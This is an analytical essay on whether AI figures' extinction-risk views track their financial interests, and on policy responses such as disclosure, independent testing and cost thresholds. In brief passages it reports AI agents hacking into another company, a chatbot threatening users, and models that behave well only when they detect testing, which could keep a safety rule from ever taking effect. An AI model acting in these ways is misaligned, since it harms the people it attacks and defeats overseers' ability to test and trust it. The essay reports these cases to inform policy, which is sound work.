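Bengio's interests are more likely to have shaped his earlier view than his current one. Someone who has spent decades working on neural networks has an obvious reason not to believe that they might kill everyone, and Bengio has since written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work could be harmful. But he and Hinton are old collaborators who spoke out within weeks of each other, after seeing the same new models, so their agreement should count for less than two independent opinions.

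Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013. In 2014, Mark Zuckerberg brought him and other researchers along when he tried to get Elon Musk to tone down Musk's warnings about AI. In June 2023, LeCun told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He left Meta around the end of 2025, and in September 2026 he still was not worried about extinction.

LeCun became more willing to criticize Meta after he left. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that the company had fudged some of the test results for its Llama 4 model. But he didn't revise his view of the risk, which suggests that he wasn't voicing it to please Zuckerberg. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because he moved from one AI company to another. Alexander values LeCun's startup at $3 billion, and rules that slowed down advanced AI could hurt it as much as they would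 hurt Meta.

We can't test whether someone's views follow their interests if those interests haven't changed. In September 2026, Jensen Huang put the chance that AI ends the world at zero, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). He was just as dismissive in 2023, but he ran the same chip company both times. He resigned in November for unrelated reasons, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. His future statements may therefore be more informative, especially if he sells his shares.

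### Amodei and Altman

Dario Amodei was worried about superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in the industry. In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that Alexander quotes that he mainly worked on safety, in a team of two, and hoped to get AI developers to cooperate rather than race. Alexander adds that Amodei kept insisting inside the company that its work was too dangerous to release. By January 2026 Amodei was a billionaire. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that he and Anthropic's six other founders are worth $3.7 billion each. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which on that estimate would leave each with about $740 million.

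Amodei's wealth from Anthropic can't have created his belief that AI is dangerous, but it could have influenced his view of what to do about it. In 2017 he wanted labs to cooperate, and in 2021 he helped start another one. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he described Anthropic as reasoning that it must build the technology itself because nobody else will act responsibly. Anthropic's founders have become very rich by acting on that reasoning.

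Some people who share Amodei's fear reject that conclusion. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks the companies exaggerate how much slowing down depends on everyone else. Smartmania reports that he thinks they could simply stop.

Amodei's emphasis has also varied. In October 2024, as Anthropic was growing, he published a long essay on how wonderful a world with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a doomer. Two years later he asked the industry to slow down.

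Sam Altman's public statements have changed more. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. In late 2023 he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. About a year later, when Fox News asked him about AI that makes its own decisions and takes over from humans, he said things didn't seem to be heading that way. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that in early September 2026, days before Coxon's resignation, he was again warning, with other OpenAI leaders, that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase.

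Of the five men, Altman best fits the theory that views follow interests. In 2015 he needed donors and researchers, and many of those who cared most about general AI were afraid of it. In 2024 he needed investors and wanted to avoid strict rules. But the evidence also changed. The models of 2023 and 2024 mostly followed instructions, while in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company. Someone with no financial interest could have become calmer and then more worried at roughly the same times.

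### People who risked money to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Patel also says in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that Kokotajlo put millions at risk. After a public outcry, OpenAI announced that it would not take back former employees' vested shares, but Kokotajlo couldn't have known that when he refused. He now says there is about an 80 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

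This is strong evidence that he believes it, but he didn't come to that view at OpenAI. Before he joined the company in 2022, he had written about AI risk for years and worked at AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers. His views were broadly the same before, during and after the job, so his salary probably didn't shape them.

Some critics also say Coxon held his views before he joined the labs. This is hard to check because little is publicly known about him before he joined OpenAI. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so he cared about safety before he took that job. A week before he quit, he had arranged to switch from training models to making them safer.

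If the critics are right, he was more likely to be sincere, since he wasn't adopting a fashionable fear to get attention. But his warning would tell us less about the danger, because an engineer who was already frightened when he arrived might have seen nothing new. Everyone else would have more reason to worry if the newest models had frightened an engineer who had been confident.

Other people have quit over safety, but it is less certain that leaving cost them money. Zvi reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* points out that researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, had usually worked at their companies for years and already owned their shares.

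No skeptic seems to have given up a fortune to say the risk is small. That doesn't make skeptics less sincere, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has no reason to leave a company that builds it. The closest equivalent would be someone who resigned from a donor-funded safety organization after deciding its cause was mistaken.

### Who chooses which employer

People also choose employers who agree with them. Former OpenAI safety staff founded Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Suppose that 100 worried and 100 unworried researchers choose between two labs, and that 70 of the worried and 30 of the unworried pick the first. Its staff will then be 70 percent worried and the other lab's 30 percent, even though nobody has changed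 their mind. Someone comparing the two labs might wrongly conclude that working at the first had made its employees more worried, or that the second lab's pay had made its employees less worried.

There are also very few cases, and we know about them because the people are famous or said something striking. Journalists don't write about a researcher who leaves Google with her views unchanged. Lists of safety resignations also mix different complaints. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* includes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that permitted "killer drones". His objection is serious, but it isn't about extinction.

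A better study would ask all the staff at several AI labs in a given year to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, then ask the same people again after some had left. With enough people, it could separate the job's effect on people's views from the tendency of people with certain views to choose that job.

### What lab staff say when asked

Coxon said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. He was reporting what he had heard from them directly, but outsiders can't check it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic also wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

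Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to get more such people on the record. In late September 2026 it published video interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that employees said their fears were sincere and not marketing. They also said the labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

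These people are criticizing an industry that pays some of them, which makes them more believable. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. That may be true, but anyone in a well-paid job would want to believe that about their work. Mary Phuong, also at DeepMind, told viewers they should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

The interviews can't show how common such views are. Palisade says that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams are overrepresented. It has published 12 of its 22 interviews, and only one of those is with someone from Anthropic, a former employee. Palisade also largely agrees with Coxon.

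By contrast, some of the lab staff the BBC interviewed that month mocked the extinction claims. Neither set of interviews is a survey, and both are consistent with lab employees being as divided as other AI researchers. The mockery is evidence against the idea that everyone at the labs is secretly terrified. It would support the charge that companies fake their fear only if the executives who make the claims were the ones mocking them.

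The journalist Jasmine Sun has gone to Silicon Valley AI researchers' parties and conferences and interviewed them off the record. In a conversation that Qureshi summarizes, she says some researchers think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. One man thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do, and he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning us, would still be in charge. Sun doesn't think many people at the labs agree with him. But someone like him could honestly tell a reporter that he wasn't worried about AI while believing it might replace humanity.

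### Permission to speak

What lab employees say in public also depends on what their employers allow. OpenAI's staff worried for years that the company could take back their vested shares if they broke a promise not to criticize it, according to *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter demanding the right to warn the public about risks that their employers weren't disclosing.

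The issue arose again in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, and that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns could be fired next.

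OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which says that OpenAI has never fired anyone for raising concerns but doesn't specify what the researchers shared or with whom. OpenAI could have issued this statement whether it was punishing critics or protecting its secrets, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they say to outsiders.

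Zvi claims that current staff are discouraged from talking about extinction, mainly by workplace culture and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies wouldn't silence their employees if they wanted to spread fear. This is a good argument against the cruder theories that the warnings are marketing. But a company might want its chief executive to give general warnings but not want its engineers to describe particular failures, which are more embarrassing and easier for a regulator to act on. Hubinger and Marks both work at Anthropic and posted about extinction under their own names, so any ban isn't strict.

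Pressure can also work in the other direction. At a company whose founders talk about catastrophe, a junior researcher who finds the idea silly might keep quiet too.

### Is there an Exxon memo?

The AI equivalent of Exxon's internal papers would show managers privately acknowledging a serious risk of extinction that they denied in public. The opposite would be a company that warned the public of that risk but reassured its board.

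Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made some early emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controlled an AI with humanlike general intelligence, and they were afraid that Musk could become that person.

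These emails match what OpenAI's founders said in public at the time. They are weaker evidence of sincerity than most private papers, because Altman had something to gain from impressing the recipient, a potential donor already known for fearing AI.

Anthropic's stock market filing is a more recent example of what a lab tells investors. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the company planned to warn them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies can be sued for omitting serious risks from a filing, so their lawyers tend to include everything, and the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers believe it. But the warning makes it harder to argue that the company frightens the public while reassuring its investors. Zvi says in *AI #192* that Anthropic's message to investors in the filing differs from its other rhetoric, so the two are worth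 comparing carefully.

The document that most resembles the tobacco papers concerns social media. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, American school districts suing Meta described a study the company began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta dropped the research, and one employee compared keeping the result quiet to what cigarette makers had done. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. If the school districts are right, Meta's conduct is a reason to distrust its reassurances about its products, but the study has nothing to do with whether AI could cause extinction.

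Nothing on the public record shows that AI companies privately think extinction is more likely, or less likely, than they say, in the way Exxon's internal memos exposed its private views on climate change. The closest match is Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press. But Exxon's public statements contradicted its scientists, whereas the heads of the three labs signed a public statement naming extinction as a risk, so Coxon describes only a difference in emphasis.

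The Hugging Face attack may lead to better evidence. California's attorney general has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over it, according to Zvi. Korbak says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, while OpenAI says publicly that it invests heavily in that ability. If internal messages showed that managers privately agreed with Korbak while reassuring the public, their conduct would look a lot like Exxon's.

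## How should policymakers treat amplified doubt and honest disagreement?

If an AI company has a memo like Brown & Williamson's, it could take decades to come out. Legislators have to write rules before then, while still unsure whether the doubt about extinction is amplified, honest or a mixture. If it is amplified, they should weaken the sponsor's influence, and if it is honest, they should look for measures that make sense even if nobody settles who is right.

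### Who pays, and how much to discount

The mildest remedy for amplified doubt is to require people who advise the public to name their sponsors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, shows how easily such a rule fails. It criticizes an article for undisclosed company ties. The article's authors added a note in October 2024 saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but not who had them or with which companies.

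Two of the people concerned, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, also worked on a report that California's governor requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed Senate Bill 1047. The title page of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives only their university affiliations, although Li co-founded the AI company World Labs and Liang co-founded Together AI. The report asks AI companies to disclose more, so it does not look as though industry money shaped it, but readers should be able to judge that for themselves.

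Disclosing a sponsor's name doesn't reveal what the sponsor left out. A policymaker who sees ten reassuring safety tests needs to know how many tests the company ran, so a good disclosure rule would make companies register tests in advance and report all the results.

Once we know who shares a sponsor, we can discount their agreement. If the errors in several people's estimates are equally large on average, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n estimates is only as reliable as the average from this many independent people:

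n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent experts, and a hundred count as just under two. Nobody has measured ρ for AI experts, but the formula shows why a long list of signatures can be weak evidence. It applies equally to a company's grantees, a foundation's grantees, and people who all learned the subject from the same professor.

Conflict-of-interest rules go further and keep people with a stake out of certain roles, but they can easily exclude too many people. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and that Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel, had investments in alternative energy. A rule against listening to anyone with a financial stake would have excluded both. It seems better to let such people give evidence but not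 vote on the rules.

Governments can also fund research themselves, but Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that the funding agency should ignore company-funded work when it decides whom to support. If an AI company chooses and pays the auditors who test its models, they have a reason to please it. A public body could instead collect a fee from every frontier lab and assign the auditors.

### Shutting an industry out

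The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty is much stricter. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests, in accordance with national law. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in November 2008, cover all branches of government. Under the guidelines, officials should meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and should do so openly. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), the guidelines have some legal weight because governments must take them into account when interpreting the treaty. Some countries have written their own versions, such as Australia's guidance for officials who deal with the industry, which is listed in Global Tobacco Index's *WHO FCTC Implementation of Article 5.3*.

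Exclusion rests on a strong premise, which Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *How to Protect Public Policy from the Tobacco Industry* describes as a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry's interests and public health. That premise is reasonable for cigarettes, which kill people who use them as intended, but it fits AI badly because many uses of AI are harmless or helpful. AI companies also know things about their models that regulators can't learn elsewhere. And the companies disagree with each other, so a ban on listening to frontier labs would exclude Anthropic's support for stricter rules along with Meta's opposition. A ban that covered only the companies that play down the risk would assume the answer to the question in dispute.

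Governments could borrow part of the model by requiring companies to supply data and answer questions but excluding them from the meetings where officials decide. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but the independent writers had full control of the contents.

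### Is missing evidence a reason to wait?

Hardly anyone opposes evidence, so "evidence-based AI policy" is a convenient slogan both for people who want good rules and for people who want delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell count Governor Newsom's veto among recent calls for such policy. They also quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep the existing rules until we understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

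*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the available evidence is a biased sample. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory also get less study. And a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth.

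To show how familiar the slogan is, the three researchers print unlabeled quotations from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer on climate in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed the California bill in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves less than it seems to, because people with an honest case for more research would use much the same words. The tobacco and climate quotations look bad because of what scientists already knew or soon found out.

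The paper's best idea is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because that rule produces the missing evidence.

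The researchers list 15 such measures, including a register of powerful models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. None of the seven governments they examined let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. (The count predates New York's RAISE Act.)

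Legally requiring companies to write internal risk assessments would also help expose manufactured doubt. Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down. The researchers quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later hurt the company in court. With a required assessment, investigators could check the company's public statements against it within months, instead of waiting for a lawsuit to turn up something like Exxon's memos.

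Skeptics will object that process rules are costly and lead to stricter rules. On cost, the paper answers that the biggest labs have already promised to do much of this work, and it calls the risk of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. This understates the burden on startups, for which an independent assessment could be a serious expense, though an exemption for small companies would help. The paper answers the second objection better, arguing that democracy is working as it should if the information these rules produce persuades a legislature to pass stricter ones.

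### What California took from tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues studied earlier industries to learn how governments could have acted sooner. They stress that they aren't accusing frontier labs of having the same motives as tobacco or oil companies.

Their tobacco case is mainly about weak rules adopted in place of strong ones. The first federal law, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this brief warning and fought tougher ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state laws. This is probably the closest parallel to AI politics, where Leading the Future has supported overriding state laws. But the parallel concerns lobbying, so it would be just as relevant if every skeptical scientist were honest.

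Bommasani and colleagues want independent assessors to check what AI companies know, under the motto "trust but verify". In the oil case, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, thought in 1968 that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25 percent by 2000, and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. An engineer later told the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt", and six months after that, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels. Bommasani and colleagues think independent assessors could have given governments this evidence in time.

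They overstate the oil case in places. They call the companies' internal evidence conclusive, although Exxon's own documents often described the severity of future warming as uncertain. They also write that the company's researchers modeled warming with "63%-83% accuracy", but those figures are the shares of projections that passed a statistical test. A more important difference between the oil and AI cases is that oil companies had tested physics they could hide, while nobody has a tested model of extinction from AI, even if an AI company has alarming test results. An independent assessor could therefore check what a company knows about its models but might still be unable to say how likely catastrophe is.

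### The case against labeling dissent

A government that suspects amplified doubt might want to single out the dissenters as well as the sponsors. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can single out dissenters safely.

In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that some dissent holds science back and that such dissent is common in climate science. They give conditions that are together sufficient to make dissent harmful, based on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A mistake can hurt producers, who may face needless rules, or the public, who may face a real danger. Climate skepticism is a problem when skeptics accept large risks to the public but no risk of harm to producers.

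In the AI debate, this account would count against a skeptic who demands overwhelming proof that a model is dangerous but takes a company's word that it is safe. It is less clear how the account applies to concerned researchers who make the opposite demands. It was also designed for dissent from conclusions that most experts accept, and AI researchers have no such conclusion about extinction.

*On epistemically detrimental dissent* objects that a hidden agenda and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm. On this view, harmful dissent is skewed science that someone has spread effectively. This definition is more useful to a regulator, because skewed studies and paid publicity are much easier to examine than motives.

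In *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann reject the search for a test that separates bad dissent from good. Every rule they consider, such as excluding people who argue in bad faith or lack the right credentials, would also exclude some useful criticism. They also argue that the usual strategies for fighting bad dissent could make things worse. They recommend building trust in scientists instead, because a public that trusts them can tolerate a lot of bad dissent. South African president Thabo Mbeki turned to fringe scientists on AIDS because he suspected mainstream ones of racism, and about 330,000 South Africans died who could have been saved.

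Trust is a harder remedy to apply to AI. South Africans had well-tested medical research that deserved their trust, but the public has no comparable research on AI extinction risk, and the best-informed people often work for AI companies. Katherine Furman, who reviewed the book, adds that experts' value judgments are often hidden in technical choices, so laypeople can't see them even when experts are open about their work.

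The book's point about values is more helpful here. American regulators found an emergency contraceptive safe for women and girls of all ages, but the government still required a prescription for girls under 17 until courts overturned the decision. More safety data couldn't have settled that argument. Some of the argument about AI is similar. Two people who agree that the risk is 1 percent can disagree about whether society should take it without either of them spreading doubt.

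Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, is more willing to confront individuals. He suggests damaging the reputations of prominent people who get the facts wrong, and offers the slogan "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". His example is Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build general AI. This was false, and one such project was at Harvard, Pinker's own university. There is some evidence that the threat works, because American state legislators in one experiment made fewer false statements after receiving letters about the harm fact-checkers could do to them.

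But Baum defines misinformation broadly enough to include claims that people later find to be false. By that definition, either Hinton or LeCun is probably spreading misinformation now, and nobody can say which. A reputational penalty is fair for a false statement about whether a project exists, but for a forecast it would punish people for taking a position on an open question. Baum recognizes much of this. He warns that attacks can make the attacker look like an enemy of free speech and can help professional contrarians, and he thinks legal bans are poorly suited to the subject. The US government's case against the cigarette makers lasted from 1999 until at least 2009, and AI changes so fast that the facts in dispute would be out of date by the end of a case that long.

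He sees motives on the concerned side too, since people who have devoted their lives to preventing catastrophe may not want to hear that the danger is small. He recommends telling each side that its goals are worthwhile before presenting evidence it won't like. For journalists, he suggests debates on questions that are really open, such as what role governments should play.

### When honest people disagree

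If the disagreement is honest, a government can ask which measures are worth their cost at different probabilities. A measure breaks even when

probability of catastrophe = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × loss)

Imagine a catastrophe that would cost 5,000 units, and a measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk. It pays if the probability is above

1 ÷ (0.1 × 5,000) = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

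A measure that does the same for 100 units pays only above 20 percent. The units are invented, but we can compare the two thresholds with estimates that people have really given:

| Estimate | Probability | Value of removing a tenth | Pays at 1 unit? | Pays at 100 units? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median skeptic, end of the 2023 debate | 0.12% | 0.6 | No | No |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 1.9 | Yes | No |
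| Median AI researcher, 2024 survey | 10% | 50 | Yes | No |
| Median concerned participant, start of the 2023 debate | 25% | 125 | Yes | Yes |

The cheap measure is worth its cost by nearly everyone's estimate, so legislators can adopt it without deciding between superforecasters and AI researchers, whose estimates are more than 20 times apart. The expensive measure is worth its cost only if the most worried people are about right, so legislators would have to decide who is right before adopting it. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different periods and define catastrophe differently.

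The skeptics in the debate fall just short of the lower threshold. They would support the cheap measure if it also did more than 0.4 units of good in some other way, for instance by catching AI agents that hack into companies. If the other benefits came to more than 1 unit, even someone who puts the risk at zero should want it. Side benefits like these can make a measure robust, which is economists' term for one that does reasonably well whichever view is correct.

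The calculation also shows that people can agree about the danger and still disagree about policy. If the measures removed only a hundredth of the risk, the thresholds would rise to 2 percent and 200 percent, so the expensive measure would not be justified however high the risk. Advocates of a policy therefore need to provide evidence both that AI is dangerous and that the policy works.

### Acting now or finding out more

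Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They say that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or speed up dramatically, and they recommend no particular policy. That restraint may have helped to produce a shared text, with Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor among the writers.

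The dilemma is less severe if a government can buy information. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the true probability of catastrophe is 30 percent or 2 percent. The average is 16 percent, so they would reject the measure that costs 100 units. If research could tell them which figure was right, they would adopt the measure in the first case and gain

0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50 units

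The chance of that is one in two, so the research is worth up to 25 units. Research that gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time would be worth up to 11.

This assumes that informative research exists. The 2023 debate suggests that little of what we learn by 2030 will bring the two sides together. But information can help a government without ending the argument. If METR reported the dangerous abilities that the debaters considered, the median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1 percent, still far below the concerned side's but high enough to justify the cheap measure.

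Reversible measures are useful for the same reason. A legislature can pass a rule that expires after three years unless legislators renew it. American pesticide regulators, one of Bommasani and colleagues' success stories, keep reviewing chemicals as the science changes. But some rules are hard to repeal, especially if the companies that benefit from them lobby to keep them. Waiting can be hard to reverse too. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program meant to count connected machines disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day, and later engineers have had to keep many of the early design choices.

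A conditional rule can appeal to both sides. Suppose a law imposes the 100-unit measure only if independent testers find a specified dangerous ability. A skeptic who gives that a 1 percent chance expects the law to cost 1 unit, while a concerned researcher expects protection when it is needed. Both need to trust the test, however, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. An AI that behaves well only during tests could keep the measure from ever taking effect. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several of his concerns "were only theoretical until this year", so at least some evidence is arriving while governments can still use it.

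### Can extreme stakes justify anything?

The thresholds depend on the size of the loss, and some people think that human extinction would be vastly worse than a loss of 5,000 units. If the loss were 5 million units, the expensive measure would be justified at any probability above 0.02 percent. With a large enough loss, a one in a billion chance would justify almost any restriction. This should make us suspicious of the reasoning, especially since nobody can tell a one in a billion chance from a one in a million chance.

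Part of the answer is that drastic measures can backfire. A ban might move development to a country with weaker safeguards. Baum notes that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so not building it carries a risk as well. If a measure has a 55 percent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 45 percent chance of adding a tenth, its expected benefit is

0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01

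That is a tenth of what it first seemed, and a slightly more pessimistic view would make it negative. If it is negative, raising the stakes makes the measure look even worse. So huge stakes are a reason to check very carefully whether a policy helps, and they don't automatically favor the most drastic one. It would also be sensible to distrust any proposal that is justified only when the loss is enormous, because it depends on how much we value future generations, and voters are entitled to decide that for themselves.

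### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would not use thresholds like these, because they don't think anyone can estimate the probabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm whatever its source. This includes fixing vulnerable software, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of accidents. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure, where one error or theft affects everyone.

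Some policies help only if a particular view of AI is right. Keeping powerful models in a few hands may reduce the risk if superintelligence is the main danger, but it makes society more fragile if AI is a normal technology. A compromise between the two views could be worse than following either one, while better software security helps in both cases.

Resilience works best when we survive the first failure and learn from it. It gives much less protection against a sudden and permanent catastrophe, which is what concerned researchers fear. If an AI took control before anyone noticed, nobody would be able to act on accident reports. So resilience is a good first step for both sides, but that doesn't give concerned researchers a reason to think it is enough.

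### Two ways to be wrong

A government can mistake amplified doubt for honest disagreement, or honest disagreement for amplified doubt. The two mistakes have different costs:

| | Government treats it as amplified doubt | Government treats it as honest disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is amplified doubt | Rules come sooner, though some sincere skeptics lose influence | Sponsors win years of delay, as the cigarette makers did |
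| It is honest disagreement | Officials ignore good criticism, adopt costly rules on weak grounds and lose the public's trust | Cheap protections come first, and costly ones wait for better evidence |

If fear were amplified instead of doubt, some of these harms would run in the opposite direction. A government that mistook the amplified fear for honest concern might pass rules that mainly protect the largest labs from competition.

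How sure officials need to be depends on the remedy. They should treat doubt as amplified if the probability that it is amplified exceeds

cost of wrongly suspecting honest people ÷ (that cost + cost of missing real amplification)

Suppose that missing real amplification does 50 units of harm. Asking honest experts to disclose their funding might do 1 unit, so disclosure makes sense when the chance of amplification is above 2 percent. Excluding honest experts from the discussion might do 200 units, so exclusion makes sense only above 80 percent. These numbers are again invented, but a government that is unsure can justify asking for disclosure at a much lower probability than it would need to justify exclusion.

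Several measures make sense in both rows of the table:

- **Disclosure of funding** exposes a sponsor if there is one, and clears honest experts of suspicion if there isn't.
- **Independent testing** checks a company's claims and also tells honest people which of them is right about the models.
- **Incident reports** make failures harder to hide, and they are useful to someone who cares only about fraud or hacking.
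- **Protection for whistleblowers** could have brought out the tobacco papers sooner. In a case like OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, it would give an outside body the power to find out what happened.
- **Public research money** for skeptics and concerned researchers alike makes both groups less dependent on sponsors.

None of these would satisfy someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of catastrophe, and policymakers would still have to decide on the 100-unit measures, a long pause or a ban on superintelligence. Even if investigators proved that a company had funded every skeptic's career, legislators would need to estimate the risk to judge whether a ban was worth its cost.
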